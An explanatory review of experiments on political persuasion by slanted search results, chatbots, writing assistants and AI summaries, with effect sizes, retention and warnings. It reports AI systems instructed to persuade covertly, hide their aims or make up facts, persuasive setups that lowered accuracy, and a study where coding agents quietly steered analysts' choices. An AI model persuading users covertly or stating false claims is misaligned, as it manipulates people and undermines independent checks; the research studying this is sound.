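People encounter politics through search engines and chatbots as well as feeds. Researchers have deliberately slanted search results and chatbot answers to test whether a single session can change how someone would vote. Some of the search experiments report very large effects, partly because of how the researchers calculate them.

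### The same thirty results in a different order

The psychologist Robert Epstein (not the Epstein who studied X's feed) and Ronald Robertson published the best-known search experiments in 2015. Epstein later presented them to the US Senate in *America's Digital Shield* (2023). The researchers built a mock search engine that looked and worked almost exactly like Google. Participants read a short biography of each of two candidates, said whom they would vote for, searched for up to 15 minutes, and then answered again.

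All participants could open the same 30 real search results, six to a page, and only the order differed. One group's list ran from the pages most favourable to one candidate to those most favourable to the other. A second group got the reverse order, and the control group got an order that favoured neither.

Epstein and Robertson wanted participants who were truly undecided, so they asked Americans to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who had competed to be prime minister of Australia in 2010. After three small laboratory experiments in San Diego, they recruited 2,100 people online from all 50 states, who rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.9 out of 10 on average. The table shows how many people in each group of 700 chose Gillard.

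| Order of results | Chose Gillard before searching | Chose Gillard after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured Gillard | 317 (45%) | 489 (70%) |
| Favoured Abbott | 316 (45%) | 228 (33%) |
| Favoured neither | 333 (48%) | 377 (54%) |

Epstein and Robertson summarise this result as 37.1%. Their measure, *vote manipulation power*, is the increase in the number of people who back the favoured candidate, divided by the number who backed that candidate at first. If 40 people in 100 support a candidate before searching and 52 support her afterwards, the measure is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%, although her support has risen by only 12 percentage points.

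In the large experiment, 701 of the 1,400 people with slanted lists first chose the candidate their list would favour, and 961 chose that candidate afterwards. The extra 260 people are 37.1% of 701 but 18.6% of 1,400, so support for the favoured candidate rose by 18.6 percentage points. The measure will be about twice the change in points whenever researchers use this design with two candidates, because half the participants get a list favouring one candidate and half get a list favouring the other. About half therefore start on the favoured side, however popular either candidate is.

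The measure also leaves out the control group, which moved 6 points toward Gillard. That matters little here because the two lists pushed in opposite directions, so the control group's shift cancels out in the average. The Gillard list left its group 16 points above the control group and the Abbott list left its group 21 points below it, and the average is again 18.6. That is a very large effect for political persuasion. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that campaign contact close to a general election persuades one voter in 800.

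Only 8.6% of participants showed any awareness of the bias, which Epstein and Robertson had disguised by moving one result for the other side into third place on the first page. But the researchers counted people as aware only if they said that something had bothered them and then described the bias in their own words, which probably misses some who noticed and didn't mind. The researchers also suggest that noticing the bias strengthens its effect, because the measure was 45.0% among people counted as aware and 36.3% among the rest. However, only 120 people were counted as aware, and the data are compatible with anything from 32% to 58% for them, so the difference may be due to chance.

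### What the searchers already knew

The effect has appeared repeatedly in later experiments. *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2016) reported an effect of 39.0% with a different election. Warning people that their results were biased reduced the effect to 22.1%, and a more forceful warning reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating results for the two sides removed it completely.

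Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method on questions unrelated to elections, with people who said they had no strong beliefs about them. The number of people supporting the favoured view rose by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9% on fracking, and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. On artificial intelligence, it rose from 124 to 155 of 246 people, or 12.6 percentage points. They didn't disguise the slant this time, and 38.2% of people noticed it.

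All these replications come from Epstein's institute, so any flaw in their shared set-up would affect them all. The results also look weaker in the smallest samples. In the San Diego experiment with the best-disguised slant, the measure was 36.7%, but this amounted to 11 people out of 68, and the three groups' votes after searching did not differ significantly.

A more serious objection is that the participants knew nothing about the candidates and had no other source of information. Someone who has never heard of Julia Gillard and spends five minutes reading mostly favourable articles about her has good reason to say they would vote for her. The search created a preference between Gillard and Abbott rather than changing an existing one. An Australian voter in 2010 would have had party loyalty, family opinions and months of news coverage to weigh against slanted results.

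Epstein's own data suggest that familiarity with the candidates matters a great deal. In the large experiment, the measure was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them fairly well. In May 2016, his team repeated the search experiment with 528 undecided Americans, using Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton as the candidates. Participants rated their familiarity with each at about 8 out of 10. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) report in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* that the measure was 14.3%, or roughly 7 points, after the first search.

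Epstein and Robertson concluded in 2016 that a single search company may be deciding more than a quarter of the world's national elections. If 10 voters in 100 are undecided and evenly split, and all of them use a search engine that favours one candidate, then moving 18.6% of them to that candidate creates a lead of 3.7 points in the whole electorate. Moving 7% creates a lead of 1.4 points. Either could decide a close election. But these figures depend on the assumptions that the company sorts its results by which candidate they help, as the mock engine did, and that undecided voters learn about the election nowhere else. Epstein and colleagues reply that their experiments may understate the danger, because real users search many times.

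### From a list to a conversation

A voice assistant gives one answer instead of a list that the user can scroll past. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2021), also from Epstein's institute, tested slanted answer boxes above search results and a simulation of Amazon's Alexa. Epstein and colleagues report that a single question and answer on the simulated Alexa produced a score of 43.8% on their measure.

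A chatbot can also respond to what users think and continue the conversation when they object. Potter and colleagues (2024) and Fisher and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models with a partisan lean influence the people who talk to them. In larger experiments since then, researchers have told models to persuade people, which shows what the models can do when someone uses them for that purpose.

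Lin and colleagues published one of these studies in *Nature* in December 2025. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The researchers told the model to be respectful, keep to the facts and tailor its case to the participant's stated political preferences. The conversations increased support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was larger among people who opposed the candidate than among existing supporters, and larger when the model discussed policies instead of personality. The team ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland around their 2025 elections. In Massachusetts, where the chatbot argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more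 than 10 points.

For comparison, the television advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved opinion of candidates by about 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, or a little over 1 point out of 100. The chatbots therefore had about twice the effect of a typical advertisement.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in the same month and is the largest study. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked to a model for nine minutes on average, then rated the statements again. On average, persuasive conversations moved people's ratings 9.4 points further than those of the control group.

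Conversation itself accounted for part of this. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by 10.5. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, because OpenAI had trained one of them further in an undisclosed way.

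Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which reply would persuade a person most. Their chatbots then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made models that anyone can download 2.3 points more persuasive, and brought a small one about level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. Telling the chatbot about the participant's views and background added only 0.4 points. A platform's detailed user records may therefore be less useful for writing arguments than people fear, though they could still help it choose whom to approach.

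### Advertisements, debaters and canvassers

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with seven models and 19,145 Americans. In the first, some people talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, while others watched a 30- to 60-second campaign video making the same case. The chatbots raised support for the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the video by 13.5.

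The chatbots also had a larger effect than advertising on views about the minimum wage, at 13.6 points against 5.9. That comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers took the advertisement's figure from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The second experiment used newer models, which argued against whatever view each person held. The average effect ranged from 11.8 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 18.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

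The comparison with the tuition video is the best available test of chatbots against advertising, since the researchers randomised people to one or the other in the same survey. But the chatbot had far more time. It typically wrote 614 words, which would take most people two or three minutes just to read, so the video may have persuaded more per minute. As Simon pointed out, a chatbot also has to get people's attention first.

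Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the models with people who were trying hard to persuade. The study used the same kind of 0 to 100 scale on ten British policy issues, and participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament among 1,154 such workers, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and earned more if they persuaded better.

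| Persuader | Average shift compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

Forty-three debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had changed the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness was not statistically significant. None of the 275 individual persuaders did better than the models' average once the researchers allowed for chance.

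The format suited the AI, however. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and everyone had to type, so a canvasser who is good at reading faces could use little of that skill. The people they talked to were strangers, so the experiment can't show how an AI would compare with a friend or a doctor.

### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether speed and length explained the AI's whole advantage by adding a version that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and kept it to a debater's length. This version did as well as the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6) and 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted AI.

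The researchers think the models are more persuasive because they make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. Participants also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it, but only about 7 points lower on making them feel understood.

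The earlier *Science* experiments had similar results. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. At that rate, removing 25 claims should have reduced the AI's effect by 7.5 points rather than 4.2, so later claims probably add less than earlier ones.

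Besides reducing the number of claims, the restriction made messages shorter and slower, so they contained fewer examples and fewer answers to objections, and readers had more time to think of a reply. The 89% figure is a correlation between group averages, and groups that made more claims also differed in other ways. Even if making more claims is what persuades people, they might be learning from each one, or a longer list might be more likely to contain an argument that appeals to them. They might also learn nothing from the claims and take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

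Chen and colleagues found evidence that providing facts is not always the best strategy. The same instruction to provide facts gave no overall advantage in either of their experiments. It helped Claude and Grok a little, but GPT-5 moved people by 11.0 points with the instruction and 20.4 without it. When another model rated the conversations, those that relied heavily on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than the rest, while those that urged people to do something, such as calling a representative, were much more persuasive. These results are correlational too, and a chatbot may urge action mainly when someone already seems to be agreeing.

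The two results are compatible if a model can make many claims without citing any sources, and Chen and colleagues didn't count claims. In most of the models tested, persuasive conversations seem to contain a lot of information. Whether telling a chatbot to use more information makes it more persuasive depends on the chatbot.

### Whether the claims are true

In the *Science* experiments, 81% of the chatbots' claims passed an automated accuracy check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. About 30% of claims were inaccurate in the setup designed to be as persuasive as possible, which the researchers estimate would move people by 15.9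 points. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones in every country they studied.

False claims might persuade better because they can be more dramatic than true ones, or a model might run out of good evidence as it tries to say more. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by telling one model to make facts up. The model became less accurate but no more persuasive, which suggests that the falsehoods are a by-product of saying more. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test.

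Accuracy doesn't seem to matter much to listeners, either. In the debater experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that the other side had made things up was barely correlated (0.05) with how much it actually had, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

This makes it harder to decide what kind of change these conversations produce. Someone who comes to support a higher minimum wage because of invented figures still has the same values, but now backs a policy that may not serve those values. She would give the same survey answer as someone who had learned the policy's real effects in other places.

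### A pound for Save the Children

Agreeing with a survey statement costs nothing, so another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations instead. Each participant talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers, or to an AI about something non-political, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years.

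Conversations with the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, and those with canvassers by 6.6 pence. The share of people persuaded to give was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and donors who had talked to it gave about 13 pence more. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, a method that had worked in the petition experiments.

Politeness is a less convincing explanation here than it is for survey answers, because people gave up money. But the experimenters had given them the pound a few minutes earlier, and people may give away such money more easily than their wages. The result is good evidence that chatbots can change a small decision on the spot. It doesn't show that anyone came to care more about children abroad, since many people already care and are rarely asked to give.

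### From a scale to a vote

A 3-point rise in support for a candidate on a 100-point scale doesn't necessarily mean that 3 voters in 100 will switch, because a vote changes only when someone crosses the middle of the scale. Suppose 1,000 voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a chatbot moves everyone up by 3 points. The 30 people between 47 and 50 change sides. If the electorate is polarized and only 10 people are in that range, only 10 change sides.

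The same arithmetic helps explain why the effects in the search experiments look so large. Epstein's participants were undecided, so they began near the middle of the scale, where a slight push can flip a forced choice between two candidates. The percentages that Chen and colleagues report also come from a yes-or-no measure, which counts anyone who agreed with the policy as a supporter and everyone else as a non-supporter. Someone who went from neutral to mild agreement therefore counts the same as someone who went from strong opposition to strong support. The 20 points from Chen and colleagues and the 9.4 points in *Science* are not on the same scale, so we can't conclude that one set of chatbots was twice as persuasive.

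Search results and chatbots both moved people much less on well-known candidates than on unfamiliar ones or ballot measures. One explanation is that people already know so much about well-known candidates. Suppose a voter judges a candidate by the share of the arguments she knows that are favourable. If she knows 4 arguments for and 6 against, she is at 40%. Ten new arguments in favour bring her to 14 out of 20, or 70%. If she already knows 80 for and 120 against, she also starts at 40%, but the same ten arguments bring her only to 90 out of 210, or 43%. After years of news about Donald Trump, almost every voter is in the second position. This explanation also fits the finding that chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed candidates' policies, which many voters know less about than candidates' personalities.

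Party labels could produce the same pattern, as Kalla and Broockman suggested for campaigns. The chatbot experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the famous candidates were also the ones with party labels. Epstein's comparison is a little more informative. The effect was about half as large on people who knew Gillard and Abbott better, and these people were Americans with no party loyalty in Australia.

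It is also harder to rule out that people changed their answers to please the researchers when the questions were about candidates rather than issues. If answers on these scales have a standard deviation (SD) of around 30 points, the 9.4-point shift on British issues is about 0.3 SD, more than twice what de Quidt and colleagues think eagerness to please can usually produce. The shift for Harris and Trump would be less than 0.1 SD. However, about a third of that shift remained a month later, when people had less reason to remember what the researchers wanted.

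The minimal effects view therefore holds up best in presidential elections, where a chatbot with participants' full attention moved them by 2 or 3 points. It holds up less well for ballot measures, local contests and policies that few people have thought about. Even there, each participant heard from one chatbot arguing for one side. A Massachusetts voter who had also spent as long with a chatbot arguing against psychedelics might have ended up close to her original view.

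## Writing assistants and summaries that lean one way

In the debating experiments, researchers instructed chatbots to persuade people who had come to discuss politics. People also encounter a language model's leanings while doing something else, such as drafting a post, looking up a strike or analysing data. Simon's first obstacle, getting people's attention, hardly applies here, because they opened the program themselves and read its output to get the job done.

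### An assistant that prefers one side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3 that offered to continue their text whenever they paused, and they could accept its suggestions one word at a time.

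The software gave the model a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society or, for another group, why it is bad. At first, the model's suggestions still tended to agree with writers who argued strongly for the opposite side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Independent judges found that 86% of the full sentences the model then suggested took the intended side.

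People writing unaided argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Those whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those whose assistant criticised it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Haste explains some of this, since the difference was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But it remained among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write the required five sentences. Participants took only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant.

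The assistants also shifted survey answers. Afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided, a shift of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant shifted answers by 0.19 SD in the other direction. Politeness is a weaker explanation for these shifts than for those seen with persuasive chatbots, because only about 14% of participants guessed that the researchers might be studying the assistant's effect on opinions.

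Few people noticed the lean. Of those whose views the assistant supported, 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted. These groups are based on the earlier views people reported at the end of the study, because the researchers feared that asking at the start would commit people to an answer. The treatment also shifted these recollections, by 0.14 SD. Random assignment should have made earlier opinions similar on average, so some people probably misremembered their old view as closer to the assistant's. People's own accounts of whether a tool changed their minds are therefore hard to rely on.

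Jakesch and colleagues call this *latent persuasion*. The model makes some views easier to express than others, and other people read what its users write, so opinions can shift without anyone writing a persuasive message. Writing assistance may also change how readers see the writer. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without one of three leading models. Readers perceived the same writers and their opinions differently in the two versions, although the writers had edited and approved the assisted text.

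### The same arguments as a list

An opinionated assistant might change minds only because it supplies arguments, as a leaflet would. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 2,582 participants, reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

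In the first study, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group had an autocomplete that offered phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A second group had no autocomplete but first read a list of the arguments used in its suggestions, and a third wrote with no help. The researchers hid the key survey question among questions on unrelated topics.

The autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the program's position than the unaided group on a five-point scale, almost an eighth of the distance from one end to the other. As a share of the scale, that is at least as large as the average effect of the nine-minute chatbot conversations in *Science*, but the comparison is weak because the autocomplete result comes from one essay topic and the *Science* result from 707 issues. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete.

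The second experiment also compared people's opinions with those they had given weeks earlier. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. People who used it moved toward its side, while the control group didn't move. Most people exposed to the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

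### Believing what you have written

Suppose a woman with no firm view on testing accepts a suggestion that exams let poor students stand out. Williams-Ceci mentioned three ways this could change her survey answer. She may feel uncomfortable about having written something she doesn't quite believe, and adjust her opinion to match (*cognitive dissonance*). She may reread her essay and conclude that she favours testing (*self-perception*). Or the argument may still be fresh in her mind when she takes the survey (*biased scanning*), as with the woman whose reasons for supporting rent control came to mind more readily after a chat.

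The list's weaker effect shows that reading the arguments once doesn't fully explain the autocomplete's influence, but the two groups also differed in when and how they read. The list came before people began writing, while the autocomplete offered its arguments one at a time, as endings to sentences the writer had already started. That alone may have made people pay more attention to the autocomplete's arguments. A preprint of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* attributed part of the influence to people putting biased views into their own writing. The comparison supports only the narrower claim in the published abstract, that easier access to the biased information doesn't fully explain the influence.

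Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of the autocomplete group who accepted no suggestions. This is hard to explain by dissonance or self-perception, which both depend on people having written the view down. Differences in who refuses suggestions probably don't explain it either. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none should, if anything, have started further from its position.

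They may still have written the assistant's ideas in their own words. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their sessions with an opinionated assistant, and analysed the logs of 1,291 such sessions. Writers often began judging suggestions before they had worked out what they wanted to say, and then elaborated on the suggested idea. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Topics the assistant suggested were much more likely to appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for text people had accepted directly. But some of this link must come from the writers' own choice of topic, because the assistant continues what a writer has already begun. Someone heading toward cyberbullying, for example, will tend to get a suggestion about cyberbullying.

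There is also evidence against self-perception. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), AI suggestions lowered people's sense that a text was theirs, and suggestions adapted to their style restored some of that sense. Writers who doubt that an essay is theirs have less reason to infer their opinions from it.

A better test would show two groups the same sentences at the same moments. One group could insert them into the essay, and the other would see them only as a stranger's comments in the margin. If both groups' views shifted equally, writing the view down would not matter.

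### Summaries that nobody slanted

The researchers made these assistants lean. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model affects opinions without such instructions. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some people read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which was told to write as a historian and teacher, to use a liberal framing or to use a conservative one. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

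| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 SD |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 SD |

Accurate summaries can differ in what they emphasise, and the liberal framing moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers alike. The evidence that the default summary moved anyone is weaker. When the researchers compared readers within each political group, the default summary had no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis gave moderate support for no effect. Each group was smaller than the full sample, so a small effect would be easy to miss. Or, by chance, the people who got the default summary may have been slightly more liberal to begin with, which would affect the overall comparison but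 not those within groups.

Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline. The experiment measures only the distance between the default summaries and Wikipedia, so the summaries might lean left of the events, or Wikipedia might lean right of them. The two kinds of text may differ in clarity as well. A companion study, *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), found that people remembered more facts from AI summaries than from expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles. A reader who learns more about why 65,000 people stopped work may sympathise with them more, even if the summary has no slant.

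There is better evidence that model-written text leans one way than that the lean changes readers' opinions. In further checks, GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events in liberal terms, including anti-union protests and race riots, even when it was not told to write as a historian.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Readers of a history summary usually know little about the event, but Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested people with relevant expertise. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts in their 2026 study, all experienced in working out cause and effect from data, had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme. They had help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

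At four points in the analysis, they had to choose between two defensible methods, such as evaluating all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme. A coin flip decided which option each agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to concede if the evidence went against it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each choice, from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for how to measure productivity. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent gave its view switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed.

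Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes nearly word for word, and 15% said where the arguments came from. About half (52%) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

This experiment measures professional judgement, not preference or political opinion. Nobody is deeply attached to one way of weighting farm data, and an analyst who thinks both methods are sound loses little by accepting the one the agent suggests. The agent had less effect on the final recommendation, for which the analysts had a numerical threshold. When the agent's lean favoured expansion, 54% recommended it, compared with 36% otherwise. If the coin split the analysts evenly, that gap is four or five people, so it could easily be chance.

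The researchers also strengthened the agents' preferences on purpose, tested only one task, and had no group with an impartial agent. Eleven other analysts chose to work without AI. Six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it, but the eleven were less experienced on average.

The 86% matters most where many people use the same model. If ten teams analyse a policy with agents that share a preference, their agreement will look like ten independent confirmations. The researchers give the example of AI safety research, where agents already run experiments and people are supposed to check them independently.

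### Telling people in advance

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that telling participants the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift in their views, whether they were told before writing or just afterwards. Telling people ought to help if they are influenced because they don't notice a lean, and the researchers had expected it to.

Three experiments from 2026 found that warnings do work in conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw only a label saying the content was AI-generated, modelled on the disclosure that EU law has required of chatbots since August 2026. Others also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide its aim.

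DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT tried to correct them, some participants read that its training data favoured the opposing party. In the strongest version, they also saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, studied 3,208 Americans to test a short, general warning that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

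Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found no such protection. Participants chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the worse fund cut the share of good choices by almost 30 percentage points. It had just as much influence when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

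| Experiment | What people learned | Change in the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing assistant is biased | No detectable change |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This is an AI | No detectable change (13.1 points against 12.6) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The AI's instructions and aim | Half as large (6.3 points against 12.6) |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI is biased against your party | 28% smaller |
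| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have instructions to persuade | 48% smaller |
| Greubel and colleagues | The chatbot's provider has an interest | No reduction |

The AI label's failure is the easiest to explain. Between 98 and 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, whether or not they saw the label, so it gave them no new information. The autocomplete warnings must have failed for a different reason, because most people hadn't noticed the assistant's bias. Orchinik and Rand also told some people which side the AI would argue, and this more specific warning worked no better than the general one.

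A more likely explanation is that people in a conversation can answer back. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who read the strongest allegation of bias wrote more and argued more, and they weren't more dismissive. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions also reported more counterarguing. Someone using autocomplete has no one to argue with and is busy thinking about her next sentence. She can reject suggestions, but when people rejected all of them, their views still shifted.

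This would also fit the fund experiment, if people who can't tell which fund is better have no counterargument. But DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that their warnings worked better on people who said they knew more about the topic, so the idea needs a direct test.

The autocomplete warnings may also have had a small benefit that the experiment didn't detect. If its 1,097 participants were split evenly among four groups, each group had about 270 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or somewhat less when their earlier answers are taken into account. In the second study by Orchinik and Rand, with 1,216 people, the general warning narrowly missed significance on its own (p = 0.053). To settle the matter, researchers would have to give the same warning about the same model to people who write with it and people who talk to it.

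People who were warned may also under-report how far their views moved, since people don't like to admit being persuaded by a machine they knew was manipulative. One of Orchinik and Rand's studies partly guards against this, because its outcome included a choice of which charity should receive a donation.

Resisting persuasion doesn't always leave people better informed. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the AI argued for the view most economists hold. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22% of those given the strongest warning.

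Disclosing a model's instructions also reveals a slant only if the instructions ask for one. A regulator could make a campaign publish its chatbot's instructions. But nobody told GPT-4o to favour the strikers in Seattle, so publishing its instructions would have shown readers only that it was writing as a historian and teacher.

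## How long a change of mind lasts

Most experiments with chatbots and writing assistants measure opinions within minutes of the treatment. A shift in opinion that disappears within a week probably changes little unless the person votes in the meantime, so several teams have surveyed their participants again after a month or two. Perhaps a quarter to a third of the effect remained in an experiment on presidential candidates, and almost all of it remained in experiments on long-standing conspiracy theories.

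### From nine points to three

Suppose that right after the rent control chat, the people who had it average 59 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the control group averages 50. The immediate effect is 9 points. If the averages a month later are 53 and 50, the remaining effect is 3 points. Retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains, is 3 ÷ 9, or one third.

Both numbers have to be differences from the control group. If rents rose sharply that month and the control group drifted up to 52, then with the same 53 the remaining effect would be 1 point and retention would be 11%.

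The ratio is also much less certain than either average. If the later effect is 3 points with a margin of error of 3, retention could be anywhere from zero to two thirds. A follow-up has to detect a smaller effect than the original survey did, usually with fewer people.

One follow-up can't show how an effect fades, either. An effect that loses two thirds of its size every month goes from 9 points to 3, then 1, then a third of a point. Another 9-point effect might lose 6 points in the first few days, as people forget the arguments, and keep the other 3 for years because people learned something. After a month, both effects retain one third of their original size.

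### Who answers the second survey

People who drop out can distort the retention figure. Suppose 30% of those who talked to the rent control chatbot skip the second survey, and their views have returned to what they were before the conversation. If the people who answer still show an effect of 3 points, the average across everyone is 2.1 points, so the true retention is 23%.

Asking the same question repeatedly can also distort the results, because people may remember an earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Repeating the answer they gave after the chat makes retention look too high, and repeating the one they gave before the chat makes it look too low.

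Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tried to deal with both problems. In the study, 811 Americans who favored or opposed more aid to Ukraine talked to a chatbot. With some of them, the chatbot argued for keeping aid at its current level. About 33% of this group moved toward that middle position, compared with 9% of a control group whose chatbot affirmed the view they already had. A month later, Walter surveyed them again under another researcher's name, with a new page design and unrelated questions mixed in, so it looked like a different study. About 70% took part, and the effect was still significant.

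Walter also checked whether the people who came back had been unusually easy to persuade, and found that the immediate effect was nearly the same among them as in the full sample. This makes a serious distortion less likely, but the people who didn't come back could still have forgotten more.

Researchers can also go wrong by re-contacting only the people who were persuaded. Suppose a chat permanently moves everyone by 5 points, but people's answers also vary randomly from one survey to the next. Those who seem to have moved by 15 points will include many whose answers were high by chance that day. A month later they will average about 5 points above their starting view, so it will look as if only a third of the change lasted, even though the chat's whole effect did.

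Random variation in people's answers can also raise the estimate of how much of a change lasts, depending on the method. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues re-contacted the Americans who had talked to a chatbot about Kamala Harris or Donald Trump more than a month earlier. They regressed each person's change at the follow-up on their change right after the chat. The slope would be 1 if people kept their whole change and 0 if they kept none. It was 0.34, and it fell to 0.25 when the researchers assumed that the 16% who didn't come back had returned to their original views.

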